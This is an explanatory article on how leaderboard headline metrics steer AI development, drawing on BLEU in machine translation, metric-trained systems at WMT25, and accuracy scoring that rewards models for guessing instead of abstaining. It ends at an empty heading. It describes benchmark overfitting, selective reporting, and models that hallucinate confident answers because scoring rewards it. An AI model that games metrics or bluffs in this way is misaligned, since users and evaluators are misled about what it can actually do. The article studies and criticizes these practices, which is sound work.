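# How Leaderboard Metrics Shape What AI Developers Optimize For

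## How a leaderboard score reaches training decisions

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies, universities and non-profit groups publish them. Developers cite their rank when they release a model, and some buyers and researchers consult the rankings when they choose one. A typical leaderboard shows several measurements of each model but sorts by only one. A developer that wants first place therefore has a reason to care more about that measurement than the others, so the choice of which one to sort by may affect what developers build.

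### Benchmarks, leaderboards and their columns

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) define it similarly, as a dataset plus a metric, and ask critics to examine both, along with how people use the scores. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by votes. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) call leaderboards based on benchmarks static, because every model is given the same tests, and those based on votes arena-based, because people choose between pairs of answers.

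The headline metric is the number a leaderboard sorts by. It may be a single benchmark score or a composite index, which is a weighted average of several scores. A secondary metric is any other measurement the leaderboard publishes that does not affect rank. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies metrics by subject, with runtime, accuracy and efficiency as primary outcomes and robustness or ease of use as secondary qualities. Here the distinction depends only on ranking, so the same quantity can be the headline metric on one leaderboard and a secondary metric on another.

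The hypothetical leaderboard below ranks three models on a factual quiz by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.

| Model | Accuracy (headline) | Wrong answers | No answer | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 36% | 2% | $9 |
| B | 58% | 12% | 30% | $4 |
| C | 51% | 20% | 29% | $1 |

Model A leads on accuracy, but sorting by fewest wrong answers changes the order to B, C, A, and sorting by cost changes it to C, B, A. Suppose A's developer has a month to spare before the next release. Cutting the model's wrong answers from 36 to 20 percent by having it abstain would be a large improvement for anyone who relies on it, but would not change its accuracy score. The developer has more to gain from a few extra correct answers. Since accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, just like an error, the developer also has a reason to let the model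 guess.

### From the score back to the model

According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a 2026 study that describes the parties who produce and read evaluations, model developers "adjust training strategies in response to benchmark performance". They can do so at several points. The earliest is when they choose text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

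*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes benchmark-targeted ranking, an explicit method for selecting pretraining data that resembles benchmark examples. A program converts the benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million documents into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar content. It scores each sampled document by its closeness to the benchmark examples. A classifier that needs little compute then learns to predict those scores for the whole pool of documents, and the developer keeps the highest-ranked ones. Even these documents resemble the benchmark examples only moderately, so the method does not amount to copying the test.

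*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports an experiment on how selecting training data for some tests affects performance on others. The researchers trained models from scratch on 70 billion tokens (word fragments) of text selected to target seven tests, and compared them with models trained on a random selection. Scores on the targeted tests rose. On LAMBADA, an untargeted test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, the models trained on selected text scored 10.3 to 19.2 percentage points below the random control. On the three other untargeted tests, the difference was at most 2.3 points. Because the researchers controlled the choice of data, this is good evidence that aiming at some tests can damage performance on another. However, the damage was concentrated on LAMBADA, and the experiment doesn't show how often commercial developers select data this way.

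Milder forms of steering by benchmark are easy to find in the open literature. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to set the proportions of topics in training text, judged the options by how well the resulting models predicted reference answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open language model, describes a suite of 43 tasks for making decisions during development. One part of the suite is for small trial runs, and another is for the final pretraining run and the stage that follows it. The developers kept four further benchmarks out of the suite to guard against overfitting to it, so they evidently expected their decisions to follow the scores.

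After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that developers choose and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A benchmark with automatic scoring is almost a ready-made training task. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), writing that teams build training environments close to the benchmarks and that models improve in those areas. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, gave a similar account in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said that developers want a new model to do well on release day, so they ask what training would help with the tests. He thought this often happened inadvertently. He was relaying what he had heard about other companies, and he offered it as one possible explanation of why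 models do better on tests than in practical work.

A score can also change the released model without changing any training. A training run produces many saved versions, and somebody has to pick one. If the developer picks by accuracy, a version with slightly lower accuracy and far fewer wrong answers stays on the disk. Picking the top scorer has a statistical side effect too, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyses under the name of the winner's curse. Each version's score may be a fair estimate of its true level, but the highest of many scores is on average too high, because good luck helped it to the top. Suppose that ten versions would all solve exactly half of an endless supply of similar tasks, and that the developer tests each on 500. Each score then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and with independent errors the best of the ten will show about 53.4 percent on average. (If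 all ten face the same 500 tasks, their errors partly coincide and the bias is smaller.)

The developer next decides which version to submit to a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that a few companies could test many unreleased versions, with unpublished scores, on one prominent arena and then release only the best. Finally, when announcing the finished model, the developer chooses which benchmarks to report, which rival models to compare it with and which settings to use.

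### Ability, overfitting and selective reporting

If a developer's score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 50 to 60 percent between two releases, the new model may really be better at mathematics. It should then also gain about ten points on fresh questions of the same kind. Alternatively, training may have overfitted the model to the benchmark's particular questions and quirks, in which case fresh questions will show little of the gain. The crudest form of overfitting is contamination, where the training data contains the test questions. The model may also have hardly changed, with the developer reporting selectively by publishing the most flattering of several versions, settings or tests. Repeating the test under the old conditions would expose this.

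Ability and overfitting can overlap. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. The first student has a real skill, but it is narrower than the contest results suggest.

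Intent is harder still to establish, because outsiders rarely see the training data, let alone the reasons for choosing it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines benchmark-specific training as the deliberate inclusion of benchmark datasets in training. It treats this as a budget problem, asking whether a developer can put its model on top given what each dataset costs to include. Branford and Kraft recall the case of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for its creation, and the two organisations kept quiet about this until OpenAI announced a model with a striking score on it. Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but readers of the score had to take the company's word that it hadn't.

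All these responses can raise a model's rank, so they are all relevant to whether headline metrics influence developers. But some benefit users much more than others.

### Why the ranked number should matter more

Most discussions cite Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law concerns a measure's value as information, so it can't be used to predict how a developer will divide its effort between a metric that counts towards its rank and one that doesn't.

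The multitask incentive model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps explain how leaderboard scores influence training decisions. The paper addresses why employers so often pay fixed wages even where they could measure performance. Its first illustration is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers. Pay for results thus affects how people divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work.

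Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a building contractor shows the mechanism most clearly. The homeowner wants attention to detail, which is hard to measure, and completion on time, which is easy to measure. An hour of either kind of work is equally burdensome to the contractor, and up to some limit he is content to work for a flat fee. The fee is the same however he divides his hours, so he will divide them as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed earns extra and an hour spent on detail does not, so he will spend every hour on speed, however small the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any attention to detail is worthless to the owner, so the best contract contains no bonus.

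Unlike the contractor's attention to detail, a secondary metric on a leaderboard is measured. In the model, measurement alone doesn't change behavior, because the contractor responds to pay. Similarly, a developer gains nothing from a published score that doesn't affect the ranking unless a customer, a journalist or an employee acts on it.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI. The benchmark's designer takes the employer's place and publishes a weighted sum of test items. The developer takes the worker's place and decides how much to spend on pretraining, on training with example answers and on reinforcement learning. In this model, the weight the designer should choose for a single item is v = xw/(x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily effort improves it, s is the noise in its measurement and r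 is the developer's aversion to risk. An item that is noisy or hard to improve should therefore get less weight than its social value alone would suggest. Benchmarks usually take a plain average of all items, which ignores these differences.

A small calculation shows how lopsided the developer's response can be. Let a developer have one unit of effort to divide between two qualities, so that e₁ + e₂ = 1, and let each quality reach a level equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The square root stands for diminishing returns: the first improvements are cheap and later ones expensive. The leaderboard rewards the developer with

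w₁√e₁ + w₂√e₂.

At the best split, moving a little effort from one quality to the other gains nothing, so w₁/(2√e₁) = w₂/(2√e₂). Rearranging gives e₁/e₂ = (w₁/w₂)², so effort is divided in proportion to the squares of the weights. With weights of 9 and 1, the ratio is 81 to 1, and the second quality gets 1/82 of the effort, or about 1.2 percent. A secondary metric has a weight of zero, so the quality it measures gets no effort.

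Suppose customers also value the second quality, and their business is worth a further m√e₂ to the developer. The second weight becomes w₂ + m. If m is 2, the weights are 9 and 3, and the second quality's share of effort rises from 1.2 to 10 percent. Its level almost triples, from 0.11 to 0.32, while the first quality falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. If m is 8, effort divides equally. If the leaderboard gives the second quality no weight but customers reward it with m = 3, its share is again 10 percent, so an observer who saw only the effort could not tell this case from the one where m is 2.

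The 1 percent comes from the square root and is not an estimate of anything. In the version that Haupt and colleagues use, costs rise with the square of effort, so effort on two separate and equally improvable items is proportional to their weights, and weights of 9 to 1 leave the second item with 10 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who compete under common weights. In that model, a higher weight makes a capability more valuable to every developer, other things equal. Yet developers differ in what they find easy to improve, and one that finds a particular capability easier to improve may still specialise in it.

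### The claim and the evidence that could test it

The claim under examination is that developers train for, advertise and game the headline metric more than the secondary metrics printed beside it. Testing this requires comparing the two kinds of metric, because an improvement in either one alone would not show whether the claim is true.

The strongest evidence would come from a metric that a leaderboard first reported as secondary and later moved into its headline score. If the ranking influences developers, that metric should improve faster after the move than before it, and faster than similar metrics that weren't moved. Training a model takes months, so a jump within days of the change probably reflects a different choice of version or settings.

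Where no such change has occurred, one can compare two metrics that the same leaderboard shows to the same readers, only one of which determines the ranking. This comparison can mislead, because one metric may be harder to improve than the other for purely technical reasons.

Developers' accounts of their decisions in technical reports, interviews and release posts are the closest thing to direct evidence of their motives. These accounts need careful reading because a company has every reason to say it is pursuing real ability. An admission that it was optimizing for scores instead is therefore stronger evidence than a denial.

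Several other factors can produce the same patterns. The most widespread is general progress, since larger models and better training raise many scores, including ones nobody was trying to improve. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a metric whose role on the leaderboard did not change.

Customer demand, the m in the calculation above, can put strong pressure on developers to improve things that leaderboards do little to encourage. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers, and seven of them wanted leaderboards to show cost. Seven also said they chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues and other people they trusted, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Eight people recruited largely through one Canadian university are not a representative sample of the market, but if many paying users behave like them, a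 developer has good reason to cut prices whatever the rankings measure. Regulation adds further pressure. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, and a developer must address these even if no leaderboard ranks models by them.

These influences are hard to separate even in Raman and colleagues' own data. They followed ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, on the voting site LM Arena from 2024 to 2026. When one of the 12 developers they could study released a new model, the developer tended to improve most in the categories where it had been furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The developers may have read the category tables and worked on their weak spots, but customers may also have complained about the same weak spots, and a developer that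 is far behind may have easier improvements left to make. The researchers do not conclude that evaluation caused the pattern, because competition and model development evolve together. A leaderboard operator may also make a metric the headline score because developers and customers have already begun to care about it, in which case some of the later improvement would have happened anyway.

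## BLEU scores in machine translation

Machine translation has the longest record of researchers guiding their work by a single metric. For most of two decades that metric was BLEU, an automatic score that a team at IBM introduced in 2002. Researchers who wanted to claim the best system published a table of BLEU scores with their system at the top, so BLEU was the main metric by convention, even where no formal leaderboard existed. Many rival metrics were proposed in those years, and any researcher could have added one to the table.

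### How BLEU scores a translation

To compute BLEU, a program compares a system's output with a reference, a translation written by a professional. It finds what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, p₁ to p₄, times a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

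BLEU's brevity penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. In that case it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length, both in words. Without this penalty, a system could get a perfect score by translating only the few words likely to be correct.

Suppose the reference is "The court postponed the trial until the end of May." System A writes "The judges put the trial off until the end of May," which means the same thing. System B writes "The court postponed the trial until the end of March," which copies the reference's wording but gets the month wrong.

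| Matching sequences | System A (right month) | System B (wrong month) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Two words | 5 of 10 | 8 of 9 |
| Three words | 3 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Four words | 2 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| BLEU (out of 100) | 42 | 88 |

Neither output is too short, so the penalty is 1 for both. B scores more than twice as high as A, although only A gives the right court date. If A had ended with "until late May", it would have shared no four-word sequence with the reference, and its score would have been zero. In practice, the program pools its counts over a whole test set, often about a thousand sentences, so the effects of unlucky wordings partly average out, unless one system consistently paraphrases more than its rivals.

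### One metric in 769 papers

Marie, Fujita and Rubino's *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems, all published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8 percent reported BLEU scores. BLEU was the only metric, with no human evaluation, in 74.3 percent of the papers, and in 82.1 percent of those from 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better than BLEU, but 89 percent of these never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Only RIBES and chrF appeared in more than two papers.

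Earlier papers had more often reported a second metric beside BLEU, so secondary metrics were becoming less common while the case against BLEU grew. One would expect this if a paper's acceptance depended on its BLEU score, and Marie and colleagues quote a conference reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave results on another metric and none on BLEU. However, this is only one review, and the survey covers the metrics authors reported, so it can't show what they tuned their systems for.

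The choice of metric could change which system ranked first. At the 2020 WMT, an annual conference where teams translate the same unseen texts, NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT on Japanese-to-English translation, a statistically significant lead. But the Tohoku system scored very slightly higher on chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and human judges also ranked it first.

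BLEU's low cost explains why authors preferred it to human evaluation, but not why they preferred it to chrF, which is also a simple string comparison and just as easy to run. BLEU's continued use can also be defended on the grounds that it let authors compare results across papers.

Comparability better explains why researchers kept using BLEU, but many of the comparisons were not valid. BLEU scores depend on how researchers prepare the text, such as whether they keep capital letters and how they split punctuation from words. Marie and colleagues scored one system's Chinese–English translations after several common kinds of preparation, and the results ranged from 36.6 to 39.5. In most papers, a much smaller gap would have counted as proof of a better system. Even so, nearly 40 percent of papers in 2019 and 2020 compared their scores with numbers copied from earlier work. A researcher who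 abandoned BLEU alone would have had no earlier scores to copy, so researchers could keep using it even if none of them thought it was the best metric.

Researchers also overestimated how well automatic metrics worked. They usually validated a metric by its correlation with human ratings, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that this method was very sensitive to outliers. If one system in the sample is very bad, almost any metric will rank it last, and the correlation will look high even if the metric can't distinguish between the good systems.

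### BLEU inside Microsoft

The best source of evidence about development decisions is a study from inside a company. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.3 million human judgments that Microsoft had collected between 2018 and 2021 on sentences from 4,380 translation systems. Paid bilingual raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the original sentence, without seeing a reference translation. The researchers then compared pairs of systems and measured how often each automatic metric gave the better score to the system the raters preferred.

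One of the metrics was COMET, a neural network that predicts a quality score from the source sentence, the translation and the reference. It was trained on human ratings, so it can give a high score to a good paraphrase that would get a low BLEU score.

| Agreement with human raters | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,344 pairs | 83.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| 1,717 pairs with a significant human preference | 96.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
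| 161 pairs of successive Microsoft models | 98.1% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| 246 pairs of a Microsoft and an outside model | 98.4% | 91.5% | 90.7% |

The last two rows, which also include only pairs with a significant human preference, are relevant to how Microsoft chose which models to deploy. Its developers used BLEU as their main automatic metric. If a new model improved on BLEU, they sent it to human raters and used the raters' scores to decide whether to deploy it. The raters would therefore catch a model that raised BLEU without translating better, but they would never see one that translated better and lowered BLEU. BLEU agreed with the raters almost perfectly on models that had gone through this filter and much less on the outside models, which had not. COMET's agreement was nearly the same for both groups.

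Kocmi and colleagues concluded that Microsoft had rejected models that people would have preferred. They state this as a finding in the abstract but call the evidence indirect in the body of the paper. They also offer another explanation, that improvements large enough to pass the BLEU filter were easy for any metric to detect. On the successive models, BLEU ranked 160 pairs correctly and COMET 158, a difference far too small to decide the matter. Microsoft would have had to show the rejected models to raters to settle it. Still, a filter that picks the wrong winner in about one clear comparison out of ten will almost certainly discard some good models, though how many Microsoft lost and how good they were is unknown.

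The study is more valuable for its account of how the company worked. Academic authors used BLEU because they needed a score that reviewers would accept. Microsoft had paying customers, private test sets and its own raters, yet it still used BLEU to choose which models the raters saw. No public ranking put Microsoft under this pressure, since outsiders never saw the scores of the models it rejected. The case therefore supports the idea that the number a company checks first guides its decisions, but it is much weaker evidence that a company will try to climb somebody else's leaderboard.

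### Optimizing for learned metrics

Kocmi and colleagues recommended using COMET as the main metric and chrF as a secondary one, and no longer using BLEU. They also warned that learned metrics might have undiscovered faults, and that training a translation system on the same data as the metric used to evaluate it could cause problems.

Learned metrics are useful for producing translations as well as judging them. Developers can use them to remove bad examples from training data or as the reward in reinforcement learning. A third use, minimum Bayes risk decoding, needs no further training. The system generates many candidate translations of a sentence, scores each one with the metric using the others as references, and outputs the candidate with the best average score.

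Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a good way to find a metric's weaknesses because it searches for translations that the metric scores highly. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used it to compare COMET with older metrics. For the kinds of error the study checked, the error rate was 4.4 percent when translations were chosen using BLEU, and 7.2 and 16.6 percent with two versions of COMET. COMET was more accurate for evaluating ordinary systems, but using it to choose translations led to more of these errors.

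*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the wider problem metric interference, meaning that using a metric to build a system makes the metric a less reliable measure of that system. In English–Chinese tests, systems that used a metric to choose their output improved most on that metric, and string-based scores fell whenever systems used a neural metric. In Chinese–English tests, using language models as judges to choose translations raised the judges' own scores but lowered scores on every metric designed for translation.

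The WMT translation competition bases its official ranking on human evaluation, but the organisers first publish an automatic ranking. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) told participants that the human ranking would be superior and would replace the automatic one. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) also warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

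Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues published the full results in November 2025 in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They report that 11 of the 36 participating teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding and nine used quality estimation, in which a metric judges a translation without a reference. For most languages, the automatic ranking, called AutoRank, averaged the scores of three learned metrics and two language models. The organisers had included the language models partly to reduce the advantage of systems that used metrics to select their output. Some teams then used the same judging method as a training reward.

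Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a 7-billion-parameter model, came first on AutoRank in 15 of 16 language pairs. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, using a larger version of one AutoRank metric and a language-model judge to compute the rewards. Human evaluators marked errors in the translations and, for most languages, scored them from 0 to 100. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro received the best human ratings overall. The table compares the two systems in five of the pairs, where an AutoRank score of 1.0 is best.

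| From English into | AutoRank: Shy | AutoRank: Gemini | Human score: Shy | Human score: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The Egyptian result is so extreme that it probably has a separate cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that a metric can easily miss if its input doesn't specify the expected variety. The Japanese result is less reliable than it looks, because different evaluators' scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.28. For Icelandic the correlation was 0.69, so the 14-point gap there is better evidence that AutoRank overrated Shy.

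Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training rewards may explain the discrepancy. This is plausible because they saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or in choosing their output. Even so, in 10 language pairs Shy was the best system in the category for small, openly released models, ahead of many that had also used metrics. Human evaluators ranked Algharb, which used metrics to help choose its output, first for English–Chinese. The optimization seems to have raised Shy's scores more than it improved the translations, though it may still have improved them considerably.

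WMT also complicates the claim that developers optimize for the number that determines their rank. Human ratings determined the official rank, yet teams trained on automatic metrics. AutoRank did have some influence, because the organisers used it to choose which systems to send to human evaluators, usually 18 or 19 per language pair. But Shy was far above that cut-off in nearly every pair. More likely, teams trained on automatic metrics because these were the closest substitute for human ratings that a computer could calculate. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every translation the model tries, and WMT's evaluators provide their ratings only once a year, after the deadline.

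## Accuracy scores that reward guessing

A model answering a factual question can say that it doesn't know. Accuracy, the usual headline metric for question answering, counts that answer as a failure, so it favours models that guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models still hallucinate, stating plausible falsehoods as fact. Three of the four authors are current or former OpenAI employees. The first version appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final one in April 2026.

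### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing has an expected score of p and abstaining has one of 0, so guessing is better for any p above 0, however small. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is better whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, provided some answer would earn the point and abstentions never do.

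An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a guess pays above a probability of 50 percent. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75 percent, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90 percent. The designer can create the same incentive by scoring errors as zero and giving L/(1 + L) points for an abstention. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, for example, a guess pays only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

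The paper separately explains where hallucinations come from. Some facts in pretraining text follow no pattern a model could learn. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

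The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, but later training can move them away from it, for instance by teaching them to abstain. The guessing argument gives a reason why developers might not do enough of that later training.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Its grader classes each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the first version of the paper, gives the share of responses in each category for two of the company's smaller models, of which GPT-5-thinking-mini is the newer. The last three rows apply error penalties to these shares.

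| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty (accuracy) | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but it has 49 more wrong answers and only two more right ones. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts GPT-5-thinking-mini first. With a penalty of 1 both models score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them.

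Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. Its accuracy was 16.0 percent, against 20.6 percent for o4-mini. They then added an instruction to every question saying that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent, so o4-mini had led because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

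The example shows that the incentive exists, but it also gives some reason to doubt that developers follow it. OpenAI released a successor to o4-mini that had slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA and about a third as many errors, and it published the figures. A company training only for SimpleQA accuracy would have taught the new model to guess. But SimpleQA is one test among many, and losing two points on it probably did OpenAI little harm.

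### How popular benchmarks score an abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. They drew from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten mark each response as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

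The tenth is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user in a meaningful way, and a 5 or 6 to fair replies that contain problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a confident mistake.

This is a small survey of what was popular in mid-2025, and abstention matters much more for some of the nine than for others. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, which gives it little reason to say it doesn't know. HELM also includes tests outside its featured leaderboard where the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. Still, Ravikumar (2026) found in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K,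 also gave no credit for abstaining, so right-or-wrong scoring seems to be the norm.

### An experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage developers from adopting a simple fix for hallucination. In February 2026 they ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

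The fix is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system outputs the first answer; otherwise it outputs "I don't know". A model that has learned a date should give the same date twice, while a model that is making one up should often give two different ones.

The researchers first asked the questions without saying how they would score the answers, then repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in each question. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the stated rule and then with it.

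| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty (accuracy) | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

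The first two columns of scores come from the same responses, so subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers. The fix cut Gemini's errors from 28 to 9 percent and GPT-5's from 44 to 14 percent. It also removed some correct answers, because a model sometimes answers the same question correctly once and incorrectly once. Accuracy therefore fell for all four models, but their scores under a penalty of 1 rose. Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the fix raises its score under any penalty above about 0.53. The threshold is lower for the other three models.

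In the third column of scores, errors carry no penalty, so abstaining can't help. When the model's two answers disagreed, the researchers therefore had it choose the better one instead of abstaining. The small gains in this column come from that change in procedure and don't show that a model that abstains more can keep its rank on accuracy.

The scores without the fix also show how much a model's readiness to guess affects its rank. On plain accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5. When the question told both models to guess, the gap shrank to 4 points. With a penalty of 1 and no stated rule, Claude was slightly ahead. The researchers warn against treating this as a controlled comparison of the models, because they used default settings and didn't equalise costs. Stating the penalty of 1 in the question raised every model's score, even without the fix. At penalties of 3 and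 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the fix because they still answered far too often, even though the question stated the rule.

The experiment shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this fix, but not that any developer has done so. The paper names no company that dropped a method for reducing hallucination because of a leaderboard. In this respect the evidence is weaker than that on BLEU at Microsoft, where the researchers could at least describe how the company chose models.

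The paper instead makes a general statement that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and algorithms. Its authors were well placed to know this about OpenAI, and it is an unflattering statement for a developer's staff to make. But it is also convenient for OpenAI, because it shifts some of the responsibility for false answers from the companies that train models to the people who write the tests.

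### Open rubrics and the case for changing the headline metric

Kalai and colleagues recommend what they call open rubrics, in which each question includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. For example, the instructions might be that a correct answer earns one point and an incorrect answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. If the question were scored by accuracy, the model would be instructed to make its best guess.

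The main reason to state the rule is that no single penalty is right for every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could injure someone. If the designer picks a penalty and doesn't reveal it, a cautious model or a bold one can lose only because its developers assumed different stakes from the designer's. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at any penalty by guessing when it is zero and abstaining when it is high. The four models could already do this to some extent. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

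The paper also recommends that the operators of existing benchmarks change how they calculate their headline scores. It argues that adding new hallucination tests as secondary metrics would not help much. OpenAI's post says that even a good hallucination test "has little effect against hundreds of traditional accuracy-based evals". A developer that trains its model to abstain scores better on the one hallucination test but slightly worse on each of the accuracy-based ones.

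The use of SimpleQA supports this view. Its creators built it to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, but Kalai and colleagues say that developers often use its accuracy score alone as a headline figure, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Publishing the shares of wrong answers and abstentions was evidently not enough to make developers quote them.

Developers do sometimes report how often their models are wrong. Kalai and colleagues credit Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical document published with the model in 2026, with reporting a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. No accuracy leaderboard required Anthropic to publish this score, although AA-Omniscience, an outside benchmark with a similar penalty, already existed. The SimpleQA error rates above also come from a system card, the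 one OpenAI published for GPT-5. However, system cards have far fewer readers than launch announcements.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

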